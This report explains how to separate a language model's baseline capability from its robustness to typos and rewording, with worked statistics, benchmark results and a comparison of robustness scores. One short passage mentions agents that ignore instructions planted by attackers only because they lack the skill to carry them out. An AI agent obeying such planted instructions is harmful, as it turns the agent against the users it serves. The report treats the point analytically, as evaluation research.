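# Separating baseline capability from robustness when comparing proprietary and open language models

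## What are baseline capability and robustness?

Researchers try to measure both baseline capability and robustness when they test language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Baseline capability is a model's underlying skill at a task. Robustness here means how well the model maintains its performance when the task changes in ways that should make no difference, such as a typing error in a question. The two are easy to confuse because a more skilled model will usually get more of the misspelled questions right too. This confusion is especially likely in comparisons between commercial models and freely downloadable ones, since the best commercial models usually start with more skill.

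Researchers estimate skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered items it answers correctly. This is only an estimate of skill, because the model may have seen the items or near copies of them in its training data (called contamination), or adapted to one benchmark's format. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera et al., 2026) defines capability as the average score on the original items. This definition is convenient and mostly harmless as long as readers remember that the score can differ from the underlying skill.

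*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight when its developer supplies the complete weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), the tokenizer that cuts text into units, a description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 are examples. The developer of an open-weight model can still keep the training data secret. Outsiders can use a proprietary model, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, only through its developer's product or programming interface. They send text to a whole system and get text back, but the processing in between is hidden and may involve several models and extra steps before and after them.

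To test robustness, researchers alter the benchmark. A perturbation is a change to a test item that should leave both the correct answer and the difficulty as they were. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, sort perturbations into four groups:

- changes to words, such as typos, split or merged words and extra spaces
- additions to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
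- padding, meaning stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at either end
- paraphrases

They accept a change if it preserves the expected answer and all the information the question needs. They checked this by having a language model judge 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. For riskier changes, such as typos and deleted words, three human experts also labeled 35 samples per combination. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Their test does not cover difficulty, which is harder to define, since a sentence full of typos may keep its answer but take more work to read.

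Perturbed accuracy is the share of altered items that a model answers correctly. It is usually lower than clean accuracy, even for strong models. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2%. Some researchers instead measure consistency, the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to every version, right or wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this as their main measure of robustness. If the options stay in the same order, a model that always answers "B" is perfectly consistent, however few items it gets right.

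### Which kind of robustness

Robustness has no settled meaning in the field. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) name the lack of standard definitions as an obstacle to comparing studies, and they list seven dimensions of robustness, including fairness under stress and logical coherence. This report uses the term for two of the seven, low sensitivity to rewording and the ability to cope with noisy input. Both concern stability under changes that should not matter.

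Resistance to an attacker differs from stability because an attacker picks the change that does the most damage. It is therefore measured by the worst case, whereas a stability test samples ordinary changes and measures what usually happens. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formally separates the two, with one quantity for how well a model withstands the worst attack in a permitted family and another for how little its outputs shift under small changes to the input. For example, a model that handles 999 out of 1,000 random typos is almost perfectly stable, but an attacker who finds the one it fails on will beat it every time.

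To tell which kind of test a study used, a reader has to look at how the testers chose the changes, because both kinds can use the same type of change. Kumar and Mishra point out that attackers can use typos too, and another survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), puts noisy prompts under adversarial robustness, alongside deliberate manipulation.

Transfer to new subject matter, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution generalization, is a separate property. It is performance on material unlike the training data, such as an unfamiliar field or language. A model that does well on school chemistry and badly on tax law may lack knowledge of tax law. The new questions have different answers and require different knowledge, so the lower score doesn't necessarily indicate instability.

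Robustness in one of these senses is weak evidence of robustness in another. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their findings, which come from light, meaning-preserving changes, may not extend to strong attacks. In image recognition, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial alterations, such as added noise, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural variation in photographs.

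### Three claims from one table of scores

Suppose a tester gives the same four-option questions to a proprietary model P and an open-weight model O, first as written and then with perturbations. The figures are invented.

| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P (proprietary) | 90% | 81% |
| O (open-weight) | 60% | 51% |

The naive reading is that P is more robust, since it gets 81% of the altered questions right and O only 51%. But "more robust" could mean any of three things here, and the usual robustness scores, computed from these same four figures, do not even agree on a winner. Someone who draws the naive conclusion might be claiming that:

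- P scores higher than O on altered items.
- P holds up better than its clean accuracy predicts.
- P holds up better because of a robustness mechanism, meaning a specific design or training choice that makes performance hold up beyond what general skill would give.

The claim that P scores higher on altered items needs little evidence beyond the table. The tester must have used enough questions to rule out luck. A hundred questions would be enough to detect a lead of 30 points, but detecting a lead of 2 points might take thousands. Both models should have faced the same items under the same conditions, and someone should have checked that the alterations didn't change the correct answers. Developers can also change the system behind a product's name, so Michaelov and colleagues argue that a finding about a closed model such as P applies reliably only to the version tested and the occasion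 of the test. The tester should therefore at least record the version and the date.

To claim that P holds up better than its clean accuracy predicts, we need a prediction, and we cannot get one from two models. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. One falls from 80% to 75% on a changed test set, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher after the change, but they would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points rather than 14. Standard accuracy "acts as a confounder", they write, because it raises the score on the changed test whether or not the model has any special resilience.

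Taori and colleagues propose testing many ordinary models, called reference models, to find how much accuracy on the changed test normally goes with each level of standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expected score. For P, the tester would need to know how other models with 90% clean accuracy do on the altered questions. If they also get about 81%, then P is performing as expected for its clean accuracy. The trend that Taori and colleagues measured concerns photographs and cannot simply be applied to typos, but the same reasoning holds.

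This claim does not build on the previous one. In the image example, the model with the lower final score is the more robust one, and O could likewise hold up better than expected for a 60% model while P still scored far higher. In a real comparison, Romanou and colleagues report that the commercial models they tested scored higher on average than the open-weight ones, but that Claude Opus 4.5 had comparable drops when they altered words or added context. The raw scores don't show whether a similar drop from a higher starting point amounts to similar robustness.

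The claim about a mechanism requires the most evidence. Even a well-established surplus would show only that P does better than expected, which could have many causes. Attributing the surplus to one of them requires a comparison in which only that factor changes, for instance between two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training text included misspellings. Outsiders cannot run such a comparison on P. They also cannot be sure that the surplus comes from the language model at all, a difficulty that Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. A commercial system may combine its model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components. If P's developer ran a spelling corrector on incoming text, P would lose very little performance to typos, even if the language model inside were as fragile as O.

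Open weights remove part of this difficulty because a researcher can run the model outside any product. But research into a model's inner workings may still require the training data or training code, and many developers of open-weight models publish neither.

### Why the two models rarely start level

The 30-point head start in the example is large, but the best proprietary model usually has some head start over the best open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly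 better. If the open-weight model must instead have a higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with, the lag grows to six months.

The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the distance between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It says its newer figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

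A later comparison using a different measure produced a similar result. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that the proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same index.

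The lag also depends on the task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which the lag was about seven months.

The same lag in months can produce different gaps in percentage points on different benchmarks. Both models may score close to 100% on an easy test and be far apart on a hard one. A tester could choose models with roughly equal baselines, such as a new open-weight model and a proprietary one from a few months earlier, though equal scores on a broad index do not guarantee equal clean accuracy on a specific benchmark. But most people compare the best available models of each kind, so the proprietary one tends to have a higher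 baseline.

### Choosing a model and studying one

Someone choosing a model often needs to know only which one scores higher on altered items. A company whose customers type carelessly, for example, wants the model that answers the most of their questions correctly, whether that comes from baseline capability or robustness. Leaving aside price and privacy, it should choose P based on the invented scores.

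Suppose the company then concludes that proprietary models are more robust as a class, and pays extra for one on a simpler task where an open-weight model has the same clean accuracy. If P's lead on the harder questions came from skill alone, the company is paying for robustness that it has no evidence of getting. Consistent with this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that extremely strong performance on a task is a good sign that a model will behave consistently on that task. They tested no closed models, because of the cost, so this conclusion is based only on open-weight ones.

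A buyer also can't rely on the ranking on unaltered questions alone, because a single perturbation changed the order of the models in 63% of the cases that Romanou and colleagues examined. This need not contradict the link between skill and consistency, since small drops in score can reorder models that are only a few points apart on a leaderboard. It is safest for a buyer to test the candidate models on altered versions of the questions its own users will ask.

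Someone who studies how robustness comes about needs to know what causes P's lead. If it is a by-product of skill, the way to get a more robust model is to train a more capable one, but if a separate mechanism is responsible, it would be worth finding and copying. According to Taori and colleagues, image recognition researchers typically cited a higher score on a robustness test as evidence that a technique improved robustness, but in many cases the model's better score on the ordinary test explained the gain. Changing a classifier's architecture, for example, added little robustness beyond what its higher standard accuracy would have predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception for naturally different photographs, but some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data still showed no extra robustness.

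## Why do stronger models look more robust?

A stronger model can lose fewer points than a weaker one even when a perturbation makes the questions harder by the same amount for both. Most questions are well within the stronger model's ability, so a little extra difficulty seldom changes whether it gets them right. Researchers can quantify this effect with item response theory, the statistical method behind adaptive exams such as the SAT.

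### Equal sensitivity, unequal drops

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and places both on one scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, only the difference between them matters:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. As ability increases beyond difficulty, the chance rises steeply at first, then flattens as it approaches 100%. Jo and Wilson (2025) apply the same formula to language models in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*

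If all the questions are equally hard, we can also invert the formula to get a model's margin over the questions from its clean accuracy. The margin is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. A model with 90% accuracy has a margin of ln(90/10), or 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy has a margin of ln(60/40), or 0.41.

Now suppose that typos add 0.5 to the difficulty of every question for every model. The margins fall to 1.70 and −0.09, giving accuracies of 84.5% and 47.6%. The stronger model loses 5.5 percentage points and the weaker one loses 12.4, even though we assumed they were equally sensitive to typos. The table shows the results for other starting points.

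| Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Absolute drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 |
| 75% | 64.5% | 10.5 |
| 60% | 47.6% | 12.4 |
| 30% | 20.6% | 9.4 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 |

Accuracy drops most near 50%, where the curve is steepest. For a small increase in difficulty, the drop is roughly the increase multiplied by the share of answers that are correct and the share that are wrong. The product of those two shares is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

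Real perturbations need not work this way. Jo and Wilson add the effect of wording to the probability itself, outside the logistic curve. If that effect were the same for every model, all of them would lose the same number of points, and a higher baseline would not distort the absolute drop. They also allow a rewording to help, and assume that the effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, and in 38 of the 56 combinations the benchmark's original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings. The differences went in both directions and reached 15 points. A fixed increase in difficulty therefore describes typos better than it describes paraphrases.

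Image classifiers show the pattern the curve predicts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a test of existing classifiers on newly collected photographs, which were harder than the original ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs went with more than one extra point on the new ones, so the better classifiers lost less. The scores also fitted a straight line more closely on a probit scale, which stretches both ends of the range much as log-odds do. But because these were new photographs rather than altered versions of old ones, the result only indirectly supports using the model on typos.

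### When some questions are harder than others

The example assumed that all questions are equally hard, so that a 90% model has a 90% chance on each of them. No real benchmark is like this. The ImageNet paper works out what happens when difficulties instead follow a bell curve, using a normal curve in place of the logistic one. On the probit scale, a model's accuracy is then

(skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + σ²)

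where σ is the spread of the difficulties. If a perturbation raises the average difficulty by 0.5 and leaves the spread alone, every model moves down by 0.5 / √(1 + σ²). With a spread of 2, that is about 0.22. The drop shrinks because many questions are now so easy or so hard that the extra difficulty doesn't matter. But the shift is still the same for every model, so a 90% model still loses fewer points than a 60% one. The paper cautions that this is an illustration of how a straight line could arise and should not be taken as the true explanation.

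The result depends on the shape of the curve, which is very different for some benchmarks. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) examined how often variants of one image classifier got each photograph right. Only simulations with a U-shaped distribution reproduced the results: the classifiers were nearly always right on many photographs, nearly always wrong on many others, and in between on few. Simulations in which every photograph was equally hard, or in which hard photographs became steadily rarer, did not reproduce them.

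The order can reverse, with the stronger model losing more points, when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, the other half are 6 units harder, and the perturbation again adds 0.5 to the difficulty of each. A model at 90% then falls to 85.4%, a loss of 4.6 points, while a model at 60% falls to 56.2%, a loss of 3.8. Nearly all the losses come from the hard half, where the stronger model starts with 80% correct and the weaker one with 21%, so the stronger model has more correct answers to lose.

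How much a stronger baseline inflates a model's apparent robustness depends on how many questions are near the limit of its ability. Overall accuracy gives only a rough estimate of that number.

### Does skill make a model consistent?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further than this and argue that robustness comes mainly from competence at the task. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to very hard science questions (GPQA). They took 100 examples from each dataset and ran every one in 24 configurations, which combined:

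- two paraphrases of the prompt
- two or four worked examples
- no noise, spaces replaced by another character, or random strings at both ends
- two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words

This produced 129,600 answers. They counted a model as consistent on an example only if all 24 of its answers matched.

Across all model-dataset pairs, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. The slope was 1.05, so 10 more points of accuracy went with about 10.5 more points of consistency. Two other measures, the spread of scores on each example and the relative drop, showed a similar trend. The paper concludes that robustness comes mainly from task-specific competence, and that researchers may not need to spend as much effort measuring and improving it separately. Romanou and colleagues, however, argue that greater scale and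 skill have not removed sensitivity to wording.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. A model that answers everything correctly in every configuration is also perfectly consistent. A model with 99% average accuracy over 24 configurations makes an average of 0.24 errors per question, so at most 24% of the questions can have an error, and the model must get at least 76% right every time. At 97% accuracy this minimum falls to 28%, and below about 96% it is zero.

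More accurate observers also agree more often by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency, which divides the agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce by the largest such excess possible.

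The same correction could apply to one model answering two wordings of a test. Suppose its results match, right or wrong, on 95% of the questions. If its accuracy is 95% on both wordings, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and the corrected score is (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or 0.47. If its accuracy is 60%, chance would produce only 52% agreement, and the corrected score is 0.90. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but after the correction the weaker model is much steadier in which questions it gets right. The corrected score still depends partly on accuracy, since accuracy limits how much two sets of results can disagree.

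Ashury-Tahan and colleagues were aware of the problem and compared their models with a random baseline, the chance of a consistent result if every configuration had a probability of success equal to the model's overall performance. At 97% accuracy, the baseline is 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 48%. At 80%, it is less than 1%. The models did far better. On IMDB, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of examples, against a baseline of 33% to 54%. On the four hardest datasets, the baseline was practically zero.

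But this baseline is easy to beat, because it gives every question the same chance of success. If a model with 90% accuracy has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get only 8% of them right in all 24 configurations. If it instead has a 99.9% chance on 85% of the questions and a 34% chance on the rest, its accuracy is still 90%, but it will get 83% of them right in all 24. Beating the baseline shows that a model's errors cluster on particular questions, which we should expect whenever some questions are harder than others. It is little evidence that the model has any special resilience.

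The regression behind the 92.4% figure mostly shows that models are more consistent on easy tasks than on hard ones. The models' average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, while all nine models were within about two points of each other on IMDB. Calculated from the published accuracy figures, about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets and only 13% between models on the same dataset. This fits the emphasis on task competence, but someone comparing a proprietary model with an open-weight one on a single benchmark needs to know whether more accurate models are also more consistent on the same dataset.

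Models with similar performance can still differ widely in robustness. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were one point apart in performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on only 56%. At a slope of 1.05, the expected difference in consistency would be about one point, and a 22-point difference on 100 examples is unlikely to be luck. On MMLU, a six-point lead in performance went with a 40% difference in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention this pair as a sign that models can differ in inherent robustness. They consider such differences modest next to the overall trend, but this one would be large for a buyer choosing between the two models.

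Even a strong correlation between skill and stability within each dataset would not show what causes it. In the Rasch example, the 90% model had the same sensitivity as the 60% model and still lost less than half as many points. The correlation would therefore appear whether skill reduces a model's sensitivity or only hides it. The difference matters when the model gets harder work, because hidden sensitivity would show up again once the model had near-even odds of answering more of the questions correctly.

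Temperature is a smaller complication. Every configuration used a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, and at either setting a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from random sampling rather than from changes to the prompt.

### Do proprietary models follow the same pattern?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also checked their conclusion against an older benchmark from *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on ten datasets of questions and writing tasks about tables. Six of the models were proprietary, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each table appeared in 35 versions, for example as HTML or with its rows shuffled. The robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on the same example.

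Across the 14 models, the published performance and robustness scores have a correlation of 0.91. This is better evidence than the 92.4% figure that stronger models are more robust, because every model was tested on the same ten datasets, so differences in task difficulty cannot produce the correlation. However, greater skill may only hide a model's sensitivity, not reduce it.

The ToRR scores also allow a limited comparison of proprietary and open-weight models with the same average performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 all averaged 0.50, and their robustness scores were 0.70, 0.69 and 0.67. If the proprietary models had an extra advantage in robustness, it was only 0.02 or 0.03, which could easily be noise. All three models are now old, and none was very robust. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the best and worst versions of the same table differed by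 0.30 on average.

Other tests have not found such a clear relationship. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), the most robust model was Flan-T5-XXL, which performed slightly worse than the top models. Granite-Instruct 13B was also among the most robust despite below-average accuracy, while the best performers, including Llama 3 70B, were only moderately robust.

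### When weakness looks like robustness

A very weak model can also appear robust, because its score is already close to what guessing would earn. On a four-option test, guessing earns 25%, a floor that the Rasch formula leaves out. We can add it by letting the chance of a correct answer range from 25% to 100% instead of from 0% to 100%. With the same increase of 0.5 in difficulty, a model at 90% then loses 5.2 points and a model at 60% loses 9.0. A model at 30% loses only 1.9 and looks like the most robust of the three.

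In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 small and medium-sized open models on questions with typos, doubled letters and missing letters. On GPQA, which has four options, Gemma 2 2B scored 23.9% both on the clean questions and with typos in half the words. Llama 3.2 1B went from 27.7% to 27.5%. Phi-4 had the highest clean score, 41.3%, and did worse on all nine altered versions. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the complexity of the questions overshadowed the typos. A simpler explanation is that nine of the 12 models scored below 33% on the clean questions, so they had few correct answers to lose beyond those they would get by guessing. On MMLU, where Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B had clean scores of 49.6% and 46.0%, the same typos lowered each model's score by about five points.

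On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, Phi-4 again had the highest clean score and the largest drop, from 50.1% to 40.3%. Kodavali and Singh attribute Phi-4's vulnerability to its synthetic training data. Its high clean score may also have left it more room to fall, since some MuSR questions have only two or three options and guessing gets many of them right. But Mistral 7B Instruct started almost as high, at 47.2%, and its score didn't drop, so a high clean score can't fully explain Phi-4's decline.

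A faulty clean score can make a weak model look even better. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on the clean questions, below the 10% expected from guessing. With typos, it scored between 20.8% and 22.2%. Its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, rose from 9.4% to as much as 28.9%. Kodavali and Singh count these two models as the more robust ones on this benchmark, but typos are unlikely to triple a model's score. When they left the questions unchanged and replaced a wrong option with "None of these", Gemma 2 2B scored 7.9%, close to its clean result. This suggests that they ran or scored the typo tests differently, and the clean score is probably not a usable baseline. A tester can catch such cases by comparing every clean score with the guessing rate before calculating any drops.

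Measures of agreement have the same weakness, because a model that fails every time scores well on them. FinQA, one of the ToRR datasets, asks for calculations from financial tables. In the scores that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest accuracy of the 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 0.63. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy, 47%, and a robustness of 0.59. Llama can have been right in every version on at most 4% of the questions, so it must have been wrong in every version on at least 59%.

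Similarly, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) may ignore an instruction planted by an attacker only because it lacks the ability to carry it out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), quoting an earlier study, calls this "security by incompetence".

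## How do the common robustness scores differ?

In the invented results, P's accuracy fell from 90% to 81% and O's from 60% to 51%. Either model can look more robust, depending on which score the tester calculates. Kumar and Mishra describe robustness evaluation as fragmented, with no unified metrics, so readers need to check how each study calculated robustness from accuracy before comparing two studies.

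### Measuring the fall in accuracy

Five scores need only the clean and perturbed accuracies. The error rate is the share of wrong answers, and the guessing rate on a four-option test is 25%.

- absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy
- relative drop = absolute drop / clean accuracy
- relative drop above chance = absolute drop / (clean accuracy − guessing rate)
- fall in log-odds = ln(clean accuracy / clean error rate) − ln(perturbed accuracy / perturbed error rate)
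- growth in errors = absolute drop / clean error rate

| Score | P (90% to 81%) | O (60% to 51%) | Looks more robust | O would tie with P at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 9 points | Neither | 51% |
| Relative drop | 10% | 15% | P | 54% |
| Relative drop above chance | 13.8% | 25.7% | P | 55.2% |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.37 | O | 41.5% |
| Growth in errors | 90% | 22.5% | O | 24% |

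The results differ because most of these scores compare the same loss with different starting amounts. Both models lose 90 correct answers on 1,000 questions. P started with 900 correct answers and O with 600, so P lost a smaller share. But P started with 100 errors and O with 400, so 90 more errors nearly double P's total and raise O's by less than a quarter.

Subtracting the guessing rate leaves P with 65 points above chance and O with 35, which widens P's advantage in relative drop. O's 9-point loss is then about a quarter of its above-chance score. Adjusting the log-odds for guessing narrows the gap between the two models, but P still falls more, by 0.79 compared with 0.50 for O.

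The last column of the table gives the perturbed accuracy at which O would have matched P's score. For growth in errors this is 24%, which is below the guessing rate. Even if typos had reduced O to guessing, its errors would have grown by only 87.5%, and it would still have looked slightly more robust than P. Growth in errors is therefore a poor way to compare models whose clean error rates are far apart.

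### The case for the relative drop

The relative drop is popular in research on language models partly because Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *PromptRobust* (2023) as the performance drop rate. They altered the instructions given to models, using typos, near-synonyms, irrelevant sentences and phrasing typical of speakers of other languages. For most of these changes, they searched for the version that lowered scores the most. Their 13 datasets included tasks scored by accuracy, as well as translation, which was scored by overlap with a reference translation. A 5-point loss on one of these measures isn't comparable to a 5-point loss on another, and the models also had different clean scores. Dividing the loss by the clean score removes the units and gives a figure that researchers can average across tasks.

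The average relative drop was 0.08 for both GPT-4 and the open-weight Flan-UL2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Llama 2 13B and 0.69 for Vicuna 13B. All of these models are now old. Because of the cost, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the instructions they had found for ChatGPT, rather than searching for ones that would lower GPT-4's performance. They warn that this may have made GPT-4 look more robust than it was.

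*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) defends the relative drop as a way to allow for different baselines. It compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the paper argues against treating the losses as equal. The relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%, so the model with the lower baseline looks less robust.

The weaker model lost a larger share of its correct answers, but the stronger model's errors grew by 25%, from 20 to 25 in every 100, while the weaker model's grew by only 12.5%. The stronger model's log-odds also fell further, by 0.29 against 0.20. Equal absolute drops can mean different things, but it doesn't follow that correct answers are the right thing to divide by. Samsami and colleagues' finding that larger models better resist misleading hints doesn't depend entirely on dividing by correct answers, since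 their smaller models also tended to lose more points.

### Two drawbacks and an alternative

In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman and colleagues identify two drawbacks of the relative drop, which are most serious when researchers calculate it for each question and then average the results. One is that it treats gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a relative drop of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. If a model had one question of each kind, its average score would not change, but its average relative drop would be about −3.1, which looks like a large improvement.

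Gains from low baselines can distort published averages too. Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna altered instructions that they had designed to mislead Flan-T5-large. For one type of word replacement, the average relative drop was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Vicuna's clean score was probably very low in a few cases, so that even small gains produced huge negative values. These would explain an average that, taken literally, means Vicuna did more than twice as well with the misleading instructions.

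The other drawback is that the relative drop is undefined if the original score is zero and the perturbed score is not. This is common when a single question is marked right or wrong, because a model may fail on the original wording and succeed on an altered one. Ackerman and colleagues note that researchers leave such questions out, which can bias the average. Zhu and colleagues' formula mostly avoids the problem because it adds the scores for a whole dataset before dividing.

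Ackerman and colleagues propose using Cohen's h instead, an established statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√perturbed score) − 2 arcsin(√clean score)

Cohen's h is defined for every pair of scores, and its size is the same, 1.57, for a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 as for a fall from 0.8 to 0.1. By a common rule of thumb, a size between 0.2 and 0.5 is small and one between 0.5 and 0.8 is medium. For overall accuracy, the size of h is 0.26 for P and 0.18 for O, so O looks more robust.

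But Ackerman and colleagues calculate h for each question, comparing its original score with the average score over its altered versions. They divide h by π, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and average the results over the questions. If each question has only one altered version, a change from right to wrong counts as −1 and a change from wrong to right as +1. The average is then the absolute drop with a minus sign, so P and O tie again at −0.09. The measure differs from the absolute drop only when there are several altered versions of each question.

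Cohen's h also magnifies changes near 0% and 100%, because they are easier to detect statistically. A fall from 100% to 80% gives more than twice the h of a fall from 80% to 60%. This is useful for judging whether a difference could be luck, but it doesn't mean that a typo disturbed the model twice as much.

The measure does not remove the effect of baseline capability either. Ackerman and colleagues also averaged the absolute value of h, so that gains and losses could not cancel out. On PopQA, a set of factual questions on which their models did poorly, this average change rose from 0.06 for the weakest model, Flan-T5-XXL (13% correct), to 0.16 for the strongest, Mixtral (39% correct). Across all seven models, the change was close to 0.4 times the clean accuracy. On the much easier BoolQ, the order was almost the opposite. Flan-UL2 had the highest accuracy (97%) and the smallest change (0.04),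 while Granite-Chat had the lowest accuracy (81%) and one of the two largest changes (0.11). Both patterns are roughly what we would expect if answers are least stable when a model gets about half the questions right. Flan-T5-XXL therefore ranks as the most robust model overall partly because it had so few correct answers to lose on PopQA.

### Why no scale is neutral

Psychologists have long faced this problem when comparing how quickly different groups forget. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines a memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two study conditions. Recall starts lower in one condition and also falls further, so people in that condition seem to forget faster.

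Loftus points out that this conclusion is about the quality of the information in memory, while the experiment measures only the probability of a correct response. He draws four possible curves connecting the two. In all four, better information makes a correct response more likely. But the same data imply that people in the weaker condition lose more information than the other group under two of the curves, the same amount under the third, and less under the fourth.

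Statisticians say two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If typos hurt O more than P, there is an interaction between the model and the presence of typos. Accuracy corresponds to recall, and how firmly a model can answer a question corresponds to the quality of the information.

The same point holds for quantities that can be measured directly. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km trip. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the initial speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. Neither speed nor time is a wrong measure, but time is the relevant one for a driver who wants to arrive early.

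The equal drops of P and O are just as ambiguous as unequal ones. Each score would call two models equally robust under a different account of what typos do:

- If typos cost every model the same number of correct answers, the absolute drops will be equal.
- If every correct answer has the same chance of being lost, for example because typos make one question in ten unreadable, the relative drops will be equal.
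- If typos make every question harder by the same amount, and the questions were equally hard to start with, the falls in log-odds will be equal.

If we knew which account was true, we could resolve the ambiguity by choosing the matching score. Loftus makes the same exception when the exact curve is known. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped isn't enough, because it is steep in some places and flat in others. The Rasch model specifies an exact curve, but it may not describe a real benchmark, whose questions vary in difficulty.

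#### Results that hold on every scale

Some results hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Loftus calls these crossovers. The clearest kind is a change in ranking. If one model falls from 90% to 60% and another from 80% to 70%, the first model's drop includes the second's entire drop, so the first loses more however we stretch or compress the scale. The same is true if one model gets worse and the other improves.

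P and O do not cross, and neither do the classifiers in Taori and colleagues' example, one of which fell from 90% to 76% and the other from 80% to 75%. By all five scores in the table above, the classifier that started at 90% lost more. This is not proof, because a scale that enormously stretched the interval between 75% and 76% could reverse the result. But a conclusion that holds under every common score is much safer than one that depends on a single score.

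Equal starting points also remove the ambiguity. If two models both start at 80% and one falls to 75% while the other falls to 70%, the second has lost more on any scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues classify such cases as borderline, because researchers have to show that the starting points are equal, and failing to find a difference doesn't establish this. They also warn against conditions so easy or hard that differences become almost impossible to detect. A test on which a model scores near the guessing rate is one such condition.

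Crossovers are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on the psychology of aging and classified only four as independent of the scale. When they showed 100 psychology students and researchers an interaction that a change of scale could remove, only four recognised that it was removable.

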